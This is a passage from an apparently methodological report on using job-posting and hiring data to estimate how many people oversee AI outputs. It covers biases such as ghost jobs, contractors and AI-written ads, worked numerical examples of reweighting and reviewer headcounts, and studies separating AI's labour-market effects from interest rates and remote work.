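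An *evergreen advertisement* is one that an employer leaves up to fill a stream of vacancies in the same job. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite an analysis by Hashizume in which 25% of NLx postings stayed up for more than 90 days and 10% for more than 180. Twenty postings had been up for the whole 16 years of data. A contractor that always needs moderators has good reason to advertise this way. Whether it cuts its intake from 40 people a month to ten or doubles it, the advertisement stays up and the number of postings does not change.

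It is safer to calculate the trend with and without postings older than 90 days, and report both, than to delete every old posting. As Ng points out, a long search can also mean that the employer can't find anyone suitable, which is quite likely for specialist reviewers. Some US states also remove postings after 30, 60 or 90 days, so the same advertisement can have a different recorded duration in different places.

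If hiring data are available, the analyst can also track hires per posting, by employer if possible. JOLTS is little help in identifying ghost jobs. Its definition of an opening requires active recruiting and a job that could start within 30 days, and Ng argues that a company with a ghost job could meet both conditions.

### Hires without a posting

The economist Steven Davis and others found in JOLTS data that more than 40% of hires are made by establishments that reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month, according to Work Shift, a news outlet that covers education and employment. Work Shift concludes that hiring depends heavily on channels other than postings.

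That probably overstates the case. An employer with no vacancies on 31 March can advertise a job on 3 April and fill it by the 20th. Davis and colleagues estimated that a vacancy lasts 14 to 25 days on average, so many of these hires may have had an ordinary advertisement. The 40% figure is better read as a sign that monthly snapshots miss hires than as the share of jobs that employers never advertise. Counting all the postings that appear during a month would catch some of the hires that a count on the last day misses.

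Job postings understate the amount of oversight work because they miss unadvertised hires. They also show a false decline if employers increasingly fill reviewer jobs through referrals or direct approaches, which can be checked against workers' profiles. Suppose a company posts 60 reviewer jobs in one year and 42 in the next, a drop of 30%, while profiles show that it hired 90 reviewers in the first year and 84 in the second. Hiring has fallen by only 7%, and hires per posting have risen from 1.5 to 2. The number of hires is the better indicator here, provided that reviewers are equally likely to have a profile in both years.

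### Changes in sources and skill lists

Over time, a data provider adds some websites and loses others, and the jobs that employers advertise online also change. The Federal Reserve (2026) says these changes make it difficult to compare Lightcast's data over long periods, so its study of AI adoption used only data from after 2022.

The NLx data contain several breaks. November 2017 is missing, and the recorded start dates cluster in January of 2015, 2016 and 2017. Meisenbacher and colleagues could identify the employer in about 75% of postings before the NLx improved its data collection in 2018, and in nearly all of them afterwards. A count of postings by named AI companies would therefore rise by about a third across that year even if hiring had not changed.

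Revised skill lists cause problems mainly when an analyst mixes releases. Lightcast reprocesses its whole archive every month, so when it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it also searched all earlier postings for that skill. A figure downloaded in 2024 is therefore not comparable with one downloaded in 2026, and analysts should keep a copy of the release they use.

A break can push the estimate in either direction. It usually affects many occupations at once, so a jump in reviewer postings is suspect if postings for electricians and accountants jump in the same month. Lightcast also publishes notices of expected changes, including ones for the UK and Canada in 2025. The most reliable correction is to follow a fixed group of employers whose postings the source collected throughout the period, but this excludes new companies, including many AI companies.

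### Contractors, gig platforms, offshore teams and internal transfers

Besides the biases above, which affect all kinds of jobs, oversight jobs have an additional problem. The organisation that uses an AI system often doesn't advertise for the people who check it, as with Google's raters at GlobalLogic and TikTok's contract moderators in Portugal. There seems to be no published estimate of the size of this bias for oversight jobs. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe contract work and the management of outside staff as hard to measure in general.

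If an AI company moves oversight work to a contractor, an analyst who searches only the company's own postings will see what looks like a loss of oversight. The company's own postings can also be hard to find, because Lightcast usually files a subsidiary's advertisements under its parent company. TikTok's, for example, appear under ByteDance. A contractor's advertisements may not name the client, but Lightcast labels staffing companies, which helps analysts find some of these advertisements. The NLx may miss more of them because it concentrates on employers that hire directly.

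Suppose an AI company's postings for reviewers fall from 200 to 80 in two years, while those of a contractor with several clients rise from 300 to 400. If none of the contractor's reviewers work for the AI company, the company's postings have fallen by 60%. If all of them do in both years, the combined total has fallen from 500 to 480, or by 4%. If the contractor started working for the AI company between the two years and now works for nobody else, the total has risen from 200 to 480. Without knowing who works for whom, the analyst can't tell whether hiring has gone up or down. A dated contract or a news report about a supplier may therefore be more useful than a better way of searching the postings' text. Product names, languages and office locations in the contractor's advertisements can narrow the range further.

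Contract work can also be hard to recognise in the data. Lightcast labels every posting as permanent unless the text indicates otherwise, and as full-time if no hours are given. When employers leave out the contract type, a switch from permanent to temporary reviewers will look smaller than it is.

Gig platforms are an even larger gap. Their workers take on individual tasks or short projects, and some rate AI outputs. Lightcast lists gig work among the postings it removes as noise, and Revelio excludes freelancers and the self-employed from its public statistics. If a company replaces employed raters with gig workers, the rating work disappears from both sources even if the amount of checking stays the same. Better weights won't help, because the data contain no gig work to weight. Analysts can look for project listings on the platforms but should report them separately, since one listing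 may represent an hour's work or a year's.

Offshore hiring has a similar effect in the NLx and in Revelio's public statistics, both of which cover only the United States. Lightcast collects postings worldwide, so it can be used to follow work from one country to another if the analyst searches in the local language. The list of countries should stay the same for the whole period and include those where known contractors operate. Portugal is one of the ten countries in the OECD's European comparison, so an analyst following TikTok's contractors there has a benchmark for data quality.

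Internal transfers, like the promotions of moderators at TikTok in London, leave no public posting if the employer advertises only to its own staff. A company's postings may therefore be the same whether it increases its oversight capacity by moving 30 writers into reviewing AI drafts or reduces it by moving 30 reviewers to other work. Revelio's hiring and departure rates also leave out moves within a company, but the underlying profiles include them. An analyst with access to individual career histories can add the moves into reviewing jobs and subtract the moves out, but only when the job title changes.

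### Advertisements drafted by language models

Employers now use language models to write job advertisements, which affects both the number of postings and their wording. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to estimate the share of text in 304.3 million LinkedIn postings that a language model had written or substantially changed. By October 2023, when their job data end, the share was about 3–4% across all postings, 5–10% at small companies, and 10–15% in certain jobs at small companies founded after 2015. Before ChatGPT, the method had wrongly flagged up to 2% of small companies' text. Today's share is almost certainly higher, because employers have had three more years to adopt the tools.

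In more recent data, Meisenbacher and colleagues found that US postings became markedly easier to read in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The change came early in the information sector and more slowly in education and healthcare, and it was smaller in public administration. The researchers suggest that language models may be the reason, although a readability score can't prove it.

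In an experiment reported in *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) tested the effect of AI-written job posts on 181,962 new employers in an online freelance marketplace in the summer of 2023. The platform offered a randomly chosen group a first draft written by AI, and 75% of the posts in that group began with one. Employers in this group were 20% more likely to publish a post, but those who did were 18% less likely to hire anyone. The two effects roughly cancel (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98), and the group made no more hires than the employers without the offer. An analyst counting posts would have seen 20% growth while hiring was flat. An updated analysis, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), put the increase in posts at 19% and still found no increase in hires. These employers were new to the platform and mostly wanted short projects, so the effect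 on a large company with a recruitment department could be much smaller.

The drafts also made the posts more alike. Short posts became longer and very long ones shorter, and the median length rose by 60%. MIT Sloan gives the example of an employer who might once have asked for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, whereas an AI draft would be vaguer. One employer in the experiment wanted an Excel database of how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI's draft added desirable skills that included "attention to detail" and time management.

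Additions like these can distort a measure of oversight. A search for checking duties may pick up "attention to detail" or "ensure quality" although nobody at the company decided to add more checking to the job. Longer advertisements also contain more sentences that a program could mistake for evaluation tasks. But a generic draft may leave out a specific duty such as "review the chatbot's refund decisions". The number of postings is therefore likely to be too high, while the share that mention oversight could be too high or too low.

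Other jobs at the same employers can serve as a comparison. Suppose the share of moderator postings that mention quality checks rises from 20% to 26%, while the share among the companies' sales and office jobs rises from 10% to 15%. Only one of the six percentage points is then specific to moderators. The comparison jobs should come from the same sector, since sectors seem to have adopted the tools at different speeds. Counting only phrases that name what the worker checks also helps.

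### Tests and corrections

The table lists each bias and its likely effect on estimates of oversight hiring. It omits missing pay because that matters only when wages are the indicator.

| Bias | Effect on the estimate | Test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven occupational coverage | Too high or too low, depending on the job and the source | Compare shares of postings with shares of hires | Reweight by occupation |
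| Duplicates | Too high | Recount with windows of 30, 60 and 120 days | Group by employer and text, and count once a month |
| Merged vacancies | Too low when an employer hires many people for one job | Look for a stated number of openings | Count openings instead of postings |
| Ghost jobs | Too high, which can hide a loss | Track hires per posting | Use hires where available |
| Evergreen advertisements | Too steady, which can hide a rise or a fall | Leave out postings older than 90 days | Report both results, or use hires |
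| Hires without a posting | Too low | Compare postings with hires in workers' profiles | Use hires where available |
| Changed sources or skill lists | A false jump or drop | Look for the same break in unrelated jobs | Use one release and a fixed group of employers |
| Contractors and offshore teams | A false loss when work moves out | Search contractors' postings in all relevant countries | Combine company and contractors, and give a range |
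| Gig platforms | A false loss when work moves there | Look for projects on the platforms | None from postings; report separately |
| Internal transfers | A gain or loss that does not appear | Examine career histories | Add moves into reviewing and subtract moves out |
| AI-written advertisements | Too many postings; mentions of checking unreliable | Compare with other jobs at the same employers | Subtract the change in those jobs |

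### A reweighting example

Suppose an analyst has NLx postings for two years and wants to know what share of US hiring is for jobs that include overseeing AI. The shares of postings and job changes below are the 2025 figures from LMI on the Web, with the remaining occupations combined. The oversight shares are invented. Each weight is the share of job changes divided by the share of postings.

| Occupational group | Share of postings | Share of job changes | Weight | Postings with oversight, year 1 | Postings with oversight, year 2 |
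|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 7% | 4% | 0.57 | 10% | 7% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 14% | 5% | 0.36 | 2% | 2% |
| All others | 79% | 91% | 1.15 | 1% | 1.2% |

Without weights, the overall oversight share is the sum of each group's share of postings times its oversight share. This gives 0.70% + 0.28% + 0.79% = 1.77% in year 1 and 0.49% + 0.28% + 0.95% = 1.72% in year 2, so oversight seems to have declined by about 3%.

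Weighting replaces the share of postings with the share of job changes. The result is 0.40% + 0.10% + 0.91% = 1.41% in year 1 and 0.28% + 0.10% + 1.09% = 1.47% in year 2, a rise of about 4%. The unweighted figure used the same postings but overweighted the decline in computer jobs and underweighted the small increase everywhere else.

The weighted figure is reliable only if, within each group, oversight postings lead to hires as often as other postings do. If a third of the oversight postings in the last group were ghost jobs in year 2, and none were in year 1, its oversight share would drop from 1.2% to about 0.8%. The weighted total would be about 1.11%, a fall of more than a fifth. The analyst should therefore correct for ghost jobs before applying the weights.

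## From vacancy counts to the number of reviewers

Corrected postings give an estimate of how many people companies hire over a period, but oversight capacity depends on how many reviewers are in post at any one time. Simple accounting connects the two:

staff next year = staff this year − leavers + hires

A company with 1,000 reviewers, 30% of whom leave each year, has to hire 300 people a year to stay at 1,000. If it hires only 150 a year, the number of reviewers falls to 850 after one year (1,000 − 300 + 150) and to 745 after two (850 − 255 + 150). The decline slows each year because fewer people remain to leave. The number of reviewers approaches 500, because 30% of 500 is 150, the same as the number hired each year.

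In the first year, hiring is down by 50% and staff by only 15%. The number of staff takes about a decade to fall to nearly half its original level. The lag is longer in jobs that people tend to keep. If 10% of the reviewers leave each year, the company normally hires 100 a year. If it hires 50 instead, it has 950 reviewers after one year and 905 after two.

### Estimating hires and leavers

A count of open vacancies depends on both how many people a company hires and how long each vacancy stays open. A company that always has 25 reviewer vacancies and takes a month to fill each one hires 300 reviewers a year. If it takes four months, it hires 75. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, found that the rate at which US employers fill vacancies varies by a factor of four across major industry groups. The rate is lower at large employers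 and higher where staff turnover is high. It also moves in the opposite direction to total employment, so in a weak labour market vacancies fill faster and a count of them exaggerates the drop in hiring. Counting new postings over the whole year avoids most of this problem.

An earlier version of *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009) puts the share of hires that involve no vacancy at more than one in six. If the share were exactly one in six, 250 hires through vacancies would mean 300 hires in total.

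The number of leavers usually has to come from another source, such as workers' profiles, and the estimated number of reviewers is sensitive to it. If 150 reviewers are hired each year and the analyst knows only that between 20% and 40% leave each year, a workforce of 1,000 reviewers could shrink to anywhere between 600 and 910 after two years.

Turnover also changes with the economy. In downturns, hiring stops and fewer people quit, according to two Google economists cited in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). If hires and departures both halve to 150, the company's vacancies also halve, but it still has 1,000 reviewers.

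A layoff has the opposite effect. If the company dismisses 150 reviewers but keeps replacing everyone who quits, it loses 15% of its staff and its vacancies do not change. They fall only the following year, when there are fewer people to replace.

| First year | Hires | Leavers | Laid off | Staff after one year | Staff after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires halve | 150 | 300 | 0 | 850 | 745 |
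| Layoff, all leavers replaced | 300 | 300 | 150 | 850 | 850 |
| Hires and turnover both halve | 150 | 150 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Staff numbers alone do not show the cause either. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a hiring freeze, unfilled departures and layoffs can all produce the same employment figures. They also warn that official US data define a hire in two ways. One definition includes everyone who starts work during a quarter, and the other only those still there when it ends. If a moderation contractor takes on 100 people in a quarter and 40 of them quit before it ends, an analyst who starts with the 100 hires and subtracts a count of leavers that omits those 40 will overstate staff growth by 40.

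In jobs exposed to AI, employers seem so far to have adjusted mainly by hiring less. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used Swedish payroll data to compare jobs with high and low exposure at the same employers. By the first half of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5% relative to the less exposed ones. The change in departures was about a quarter as large as the change in hires. They cite a US study of résumés with a similar result. This is encouraging for analysts who use job postings, but Swedish law restricts dismissals, and contractors elsewhere can cut staff overnight, as happened to Google's raters. Analysts should therefore also search for layoff notices and news reports.

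### Staff and the volume of AI output

Even an accurate count of reviewers says little about oversight until the analyst sets it against the amount of work. Gan provides a formula for the *checked share*, the fraction of AI outputs that receive a check by a person or a mechanical test:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × C ÷ (u × G)

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, C is the reviewers' total capacity, u is the capacity each output requires, and G is the number of outputs. The result cannot exceed 100%.

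In Gan's example, machines check 20% of the output and the reviewers have capacity for half of the rest, so the checked share is 20% + 80% × 0.5 = 60%. If the volume of output doubles, the same reviewers have capacity for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%. This drop can happen without anyone losing a job or vacancies changing.

The formula allows a comparison between a hiring cut and a rise in volume. If the 1,000 reviewers can initially do half of the human checking, two years of halved hiring reduce the checked share from 60% to about 50%. Doubling the volume instead, with staff numbers unchanged, reduces it to 40%, and the two together reduce it to about 35%. To get back to 60% after the volume doubles, the company would need 2,000 reviewers or a mechanical share of about 47%, up from 20%.

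It could also halve the time for each check, as GlobalLogic did for one of Google's raters. The formula would then give 60% again, because it counts a hurried check the same as a careful one. So u should be the time a proper check takes, which may be longer than the time the employer allows.

The volume of output and the amount of checking are seldom both public, but Gan found one case in academic publishing where they are. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes every paper it reviews, along with the reviews. The papers are not AI outputs in the usual sense, although AI has made them easier to produce. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, and reviews from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021, partly because ICLR has required an author of every submission to register as a reviewer since 2025. Vacancy data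 would have shown none of this growth in reviewing.

The reviews may have become less thorough. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers now report slightly less confidence in their judgements. But reviews in 2019 averaged 404 words, so the evidence is weak. Gan also estimates that 52% of submissions make claims that someone could in principle test by re-running code. ICLR does not re-run it, so the mechanical share there is close to zero. The value of m should reflect only the tests an organisation actually runs.

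### Testing whether AI caused a fall

A fall in the checked share weakens oversight whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether the fall is likely to last. Hiring that fell because of high interest rates may recover when rates come down, while jobs that AI has taken over may not return. The usual way to test whether AI is the cause is to compare jobs or companies with more and less exposure to AI, before and after an advance in AI. The comparison is convincing only if the two groups followed similar trends beforehand and nothing else affected them differently at the same time.

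The strongest recent evidence that AI reduces hiring comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). It covers 34.8 million US job postings by 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026, about 18% of Lightcast's US postings for that period. The researchers inferred each company's exposure to AI agents from its share price. A company has high exposure if its shares did unusually well in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. The researchers measured this use by how much text AI models processed while working as agents, which means calling on other software to carry out a task. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models.

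Share prices are an indirect measure, so Borri and colleagues checked whether exposed companies later wrote more about AI agents in their official filings, and found that they did. In an average six-month period, 5.5% of companies mentioned agents, and that share was 1.39 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

A company with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. These figures control for industry, size, profitability and other factors. A change in a company's prospects could still affect both its share price and its hiring, so the researchers also fixed each company's exposure at its level just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more autonomous version of its coding agent. Over the six months after the release, posting growth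 was 4.73% lower per standard deviation of exposure. The gap was not statistically significant in any month from January 2024 until the release, and the estimate was negative in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. When the researchers compared postings for the same occupation at different companies, the six-month figure was 3.28%.

They found no significant effect for senior jobs. When they also controlled for exposure to AI in general, growth was an estimated 0.39% lower for senior jobs and 4.54% lower for the others, a significant difference. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools also hardly fell, and advertised pay did not decline. Senior staff often review other people's work, but these results don't show that oversight jobs are safe, because many reviewers are not senior. TikTok's moderators, for example, do little but review and are not senior staff.

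The evidence from before the release makes this study better than most, but the explanation is uncertain. A coding agent would presumably affect technology companies most, but the estimate for technology and telecoms was small and not significant, while the estimate for healthcare was 6.71%. The sample also omits private companies, including any private contractors that employ reviewers. The effect on staff numbers would be modest at first. If the company with 1,000 reviewers hired 4.73% fewer people for a year, it would hire 286 instead of 300 and end the year with 986 reviewers.

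In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a larger effect in Texas, using a different measure of exposure. They used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate, and compared postings for different occupations in the same industry. For every additional 10 percentage points in that share, postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 than before the release of ChatGPT, and about 8% lower by early 2025. Ten points is a wide gap, since the estimated share for medical records technicians is nearly 5%.

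Companies present throughout the period cut their postings by a similar amount, 8–9% by early 2026, so the decline doesn't come mainly from new companies that need fewer people. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, also combines Lightcast postings with an exposure measure from Anthropic, but reaches a different conclusion. It finds that postings for exposed occupations had begun to fall behind before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. The disagreement may come partly from the method, because Dodini and Smith compare occupations within an industry, so a general slump in technology hiring has less effect on their estimate. But if exposed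 occupations were already falling behind, some of the decline they measure after ChatGPT would have happened anyway.

Unlike Borri and colleagues, the New York Fed also found no divergence between junior and senior postings in exposed occupations. But its data end in 2025, so they cover little of the period in which AI agents became common.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effects from those of higher rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in sectors sensitive to interest rates. They are the Google economists whose work Axios reported, and their employer has an interest in the answer, but other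 researchers have found evidence supporting their argument.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses US unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupational group. In groups exposed to AI, the risk began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposure to AI appeared to have a large effect after the release when the researchers left interest rates out of their model, but the apparent effect of AI exposure disappeared when they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure.

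Earlier recessions produced a similar pattern without generative AI. Meng and Chen found that young workers' employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16%, relative to older workers and other industries. When they applied the same classification to the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, they found falls of about 15% and 18%. But in those downturns exposed industries also cut older workers, which they do not seem to have done this time.

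Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for why exposed jobs did worse than others. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. The paper accepts that other causes probably explain part of the early decline. With controls for changes in each company's total employment, the fall among young workers in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024.

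Neither explanation fits the Swedish data well. Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and job advertisements began to fall immediately. Lodefalk and colleagues found that advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, with no clear further drop after ChatGPT. The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. But the researchers also found that an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its sensitivity to interest rates, so the extra 12% fall remains unexplained.

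### Remote work

Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work. A difference between exposed and unexposed jobs can therefore include the effects of remote work.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose people can do 80% of AI-exposed jobs from home, but only 20% of other jobs. For reasons unrelated to AI, postings fall by 23% for jobs that people can do from home and by 3% for the rest. Total postings then fall by 19% for exposed jobs and 7% for the others, a gap of 12 percentage points that AI did not cause.

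Lambert and Schindler tested for this in a study of junior workers' share of hiring, using 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they modelled exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in that share by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that remote work makes inexperienced staff harder to supervise and train.

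The finding is a serious problem for studies that rely on occupational exposure scores, but it concerns the mix of junior and senior hires. It does not show that remote work reduced total hiring, of reviewers or anyone else. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) also report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that their results hold when they exclude occupations that can be done remotely. Remote work does not easily explain the results of Borri and colleagues either, who found that postings for on-site jobs fell at least as much as those for remote and hybrid jobs.

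Controlling for remote work can also hide some of AI's effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that remote jobs fell from 6.1% of postings before ChatGPT to 5.1% afterwards, and that they were much more exposed to AI than other jobs. Part of that fall may be a general return to the office. But if companies are using AI to replace remote workers in particular, a model that includes both AI exposure and remote work may attribute the loss to remote work. It is safest to report the estimate with and without the control.

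### Growth in evaluation-heavy occupations

Gan's scores for execution and evaluation separate people who produce work from people who judge it, which studies of exposure do not do. The results are more hopeful for jobs that involve checking. White-collar occupations with more evaluation grew faster between 2019 and 2025. Gan also split occupations by how much execution they involve and how much people use Claude for their tasks. Between 2022 and 2025, employment shrank only in the group high on both, by 4.6%. In occupations with high AI use but less execution, it grew by between 3% and 4%.

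The advantage of evaluation-heavy occupations is much older than generative AI, however. For every 0.1 increase in an occupation's execution score, on a scale from 0 to 1, annual employment growth was lower by about:

| Period | Shortfall in annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 |

Gan found no statistically significant break after 2022. The test could detect only changes of about 0.9 points a year or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of AI. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates made little difference to Gan's results for 2019–2025, but Gan did not control for remote work.

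Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad families of occupations. Health, education and management involve more evaluation than office support, and they have grown for many reasons. When Gan compared occupations within the same family, the execution effect for 2019–2025 shrank by about four fifths and was no longer significant. The growth of occupations that involve a lot of evaluation is therefore weak evidence that employers are hiring more people to check AI.

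### Applying the comparison to reviewers

None of these studies isolates people who oversee AI, so an analyst has to build the comparison from employers' records or postings. The most useful extra information is the date on which each company began to automate its checking. Suppose company A introduces an automated moderation tool and company B does not. Over the next year, postings change as follows:

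| | Moderators | Other jobs that people can do from home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | −30% | −18% | −12 points |
| Company B | −10% | −8% | −2 points |

Moderator postings fell by 12 points more than other postings at company A, and by 2 points more at company B. The 10-point difference between these gaps is the estimated effect of the tool. A hiring freeze across company A or a general decline in remote work would not produce this difference, because either would also affect the comparison jobs.

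The estimate could still be wrong if company A bought the tool because it had already decided to cut moderation. The analyst should make the same comparison for the year before the tool arrived. If company A's moderator postings were already falling by 7 points more than its other postings, and company B's by 2, then 5 of the 10 points were there before the tool. The analyst should also check whether company A moved the work to a contractor, since some or all of the other 5 points may then reflect reviewers who now work for the contractor.

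## Reading skill and experience requirements

A company can remove the judgement from a job without changing its title. Suppose an insurer advertises in 2023 for a claims reviewer to "assess each claim and decide whether to pay it". In 2026 it advertises under the same title for someone to "send out the claims system's decisions and answer customers' questions". Neither a count of postings nor a score based only on the occupation would show this change. An analyst has to read the text to see that software now makes the decision.

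Employers have cut duties from jobs they still advertise. According to Revelio Labs' *The Tasks You Won't See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025), tasks that AI could plausibly do fell from 29% of the tasks in job postings in early 2022 to 25.5% in early 2025. Some of that drop occurred within occupations, where employers cut duties such as balance-sheet reconciliation and financial compliance. Revelio Labs interprets the cuts as a move away from routine data work and towards judgement. That doesn't fit reconciliation very well, because comparing two sets of records and investigating any differences is an evaluation task, even if it follows fixed rules.

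Companies that adopt generative AI seem to make these cuts mainly in junior jobs. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used a language model to match a sample of US job postings to O\*NET tasks. After 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less common in adopting companies' junior postings, but not in their senior ones. They also found little sign that tasks typical of senior staff had moved into junior postings. As advertised, then, junior jobs lost duties without gaining work that requires more judgement.

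### Changes in mix and changes in content

The average content of job postings can change because employers advertise different jobs, or because the same jobs involve different tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, by three researchers at Purdue University, separates these two causes. It measures exposure to AI, but an analyst can measure oversight the same way by asking a different question about each task.

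The researchers grouped more than 188 million US postings from Lightcast, dated January 2021 to June 2025, by occupation, industry and seniority. They drew a random 5% from each group in every half-year, about 9.4 million postings in total. A language model then listed three to ten tasks for each posting. They told it to use only duties in the text and not to guess from the job title.

A second model put each task into one of three classes. A task is directly exposed if an ordinary AI tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built around the tool, and otherwise it is unexposed. The score of a posting is:

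exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share of tasks indirectly exposed

Tasks linked to specialised skills count double in a posting's exposure score. One posting for a senior technical consultant, with six directly exposed tasks and two indirectly exposed ones, scored 0.87 out of 1.

The researchers then compared each quarter with 2021 and split the change in average exposure into three parts:

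- mix effect = sum of (change in a job's share of postings × its starting exposure)
- content effect = sum of (a job's starting share of postings × change in its exposure)
- interaction = sum of (change in share × change in exposure)

From the third quarter of 2023 onward, the mix effect accounted for 52%, the content effect for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. The researchers calculated these figures by adding up the sizes of the effects regardless of sign, so the percentages are not shares of the net decline. The decline was also small, from an average exposure of 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards.

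Revelio Labs, by contrast, attributes 84% of the decline it measured to changes in which occupations employers advertise and only 16% to changes within those occupations. The Purdue researchers used narrower job categories, which should leave less room for change within each category, yet they found more of it. The disagreement probably comes from differences in how the two groups identified tasks or calculated the percentages. Both found some change within jobs, but its size is uncertain.

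When a job's AI exposure falls, the share of checking in the job can either rise or fall. Gan also scored O\*NET tasks for AI capability. AI can do well at both entering tax return information into a computer, which is pure execution, and checking finished work for spelling and punctuation, which is almost pure evaluation. An employer who drops either task from a job lowers its exposure, but dropping the data entry raises the share of checking, while dropping the proofreading reduces it. Among white-collar occupations, Gan found a correlation of only −0.35 between the execution score and the share of tasks that AI can do, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

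### Splitting a change in oversight content

To apply the method to oversight, the analyst asks of each task whether the worker judges something that an AI system produced. The share of a posting's tasks that meet this test is its oversight content. Suppose a company's postings change as follows:

| | Share of postings, year 1 | Share of postings, year 2 | Oversight content, year 1 | Oversight content, year 2 |
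|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Other jobs | 60% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

Average oversight content falls from 26% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%) to 19% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%), a drop of seven percentage points. The three effects are:

- mix: (−0.1 × 50) + (0.1 × 10) = −4 points
- content: (0.4 × −10) + (0.6 × 0) = −4 points
- interaction: (−0.1 × −10) + (0.1 × 0) = +1 point

The interaction is positive because the content effect applies the cut in checking to 40% of postings, although reviewers make up only 30% of postings by year 2. An analyst who scored every reviewer posting at a fixed 50% would calculate a new average of 22% and miss three points of the seven-point fall.

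If the analyst ignored the signs of the effects, as the Purdue researchers did, mix and content would each account for 44% and the interaction for 11%. As shares of the net decline, the three effects would be 57%, 57% and −14%. Reporting the effects in percentage points is clearer.

These figures are averages, so the total also needs checking. If the company published 1,000 postings in each year, the oversight content was equivalent to 260 full jobs in year 1 and 190 in year 2. But if it published 1,333 postings in year 2, it advertised for about 400 reviewers in both years, and the total fell only from 260 to about 253. The mix effect is −4 points in both cases, but in the second it reflects growth in other jobs rather than a drop in reviewer recruitment.

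The method also leaves out jobs that appear in only one of the two periods. If a company abolishes a reviewing job, that job drops out of the comparison, so the analyst should list new and discontinued jobs separately. The limit of ten tasks per posting can also exclude checking duties listed at the end of a long posting.

### What rising requirements can mean

Besides duties, job postings state requirements such as a degree, certain skills or years of experience. If these requirements rise, the work may have become harder. Suppose an automated system handles the obvious cases in content moderation and sends only the ambiguous ones to people. The company may then want fewer but more experienced moderators, and each may exercise more judgement than before.

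Employers can also ask for more when many people are looking for work, because they can still fill the job. Requirements may therefore rise in a recession even if the work stays the same. Gan cites research by Yu and colleagues on the Chinese recruitment platform Zhaopin. They found that after ChatGPT's release, occupations more exposed to AI attracted more applications, but employers sent fewer positive replies. Advertisements for these occupations also listed more skills, and more complex ones. AI may have changed the work, but employers with more applicants to choose from could have raised their requirements anyway.

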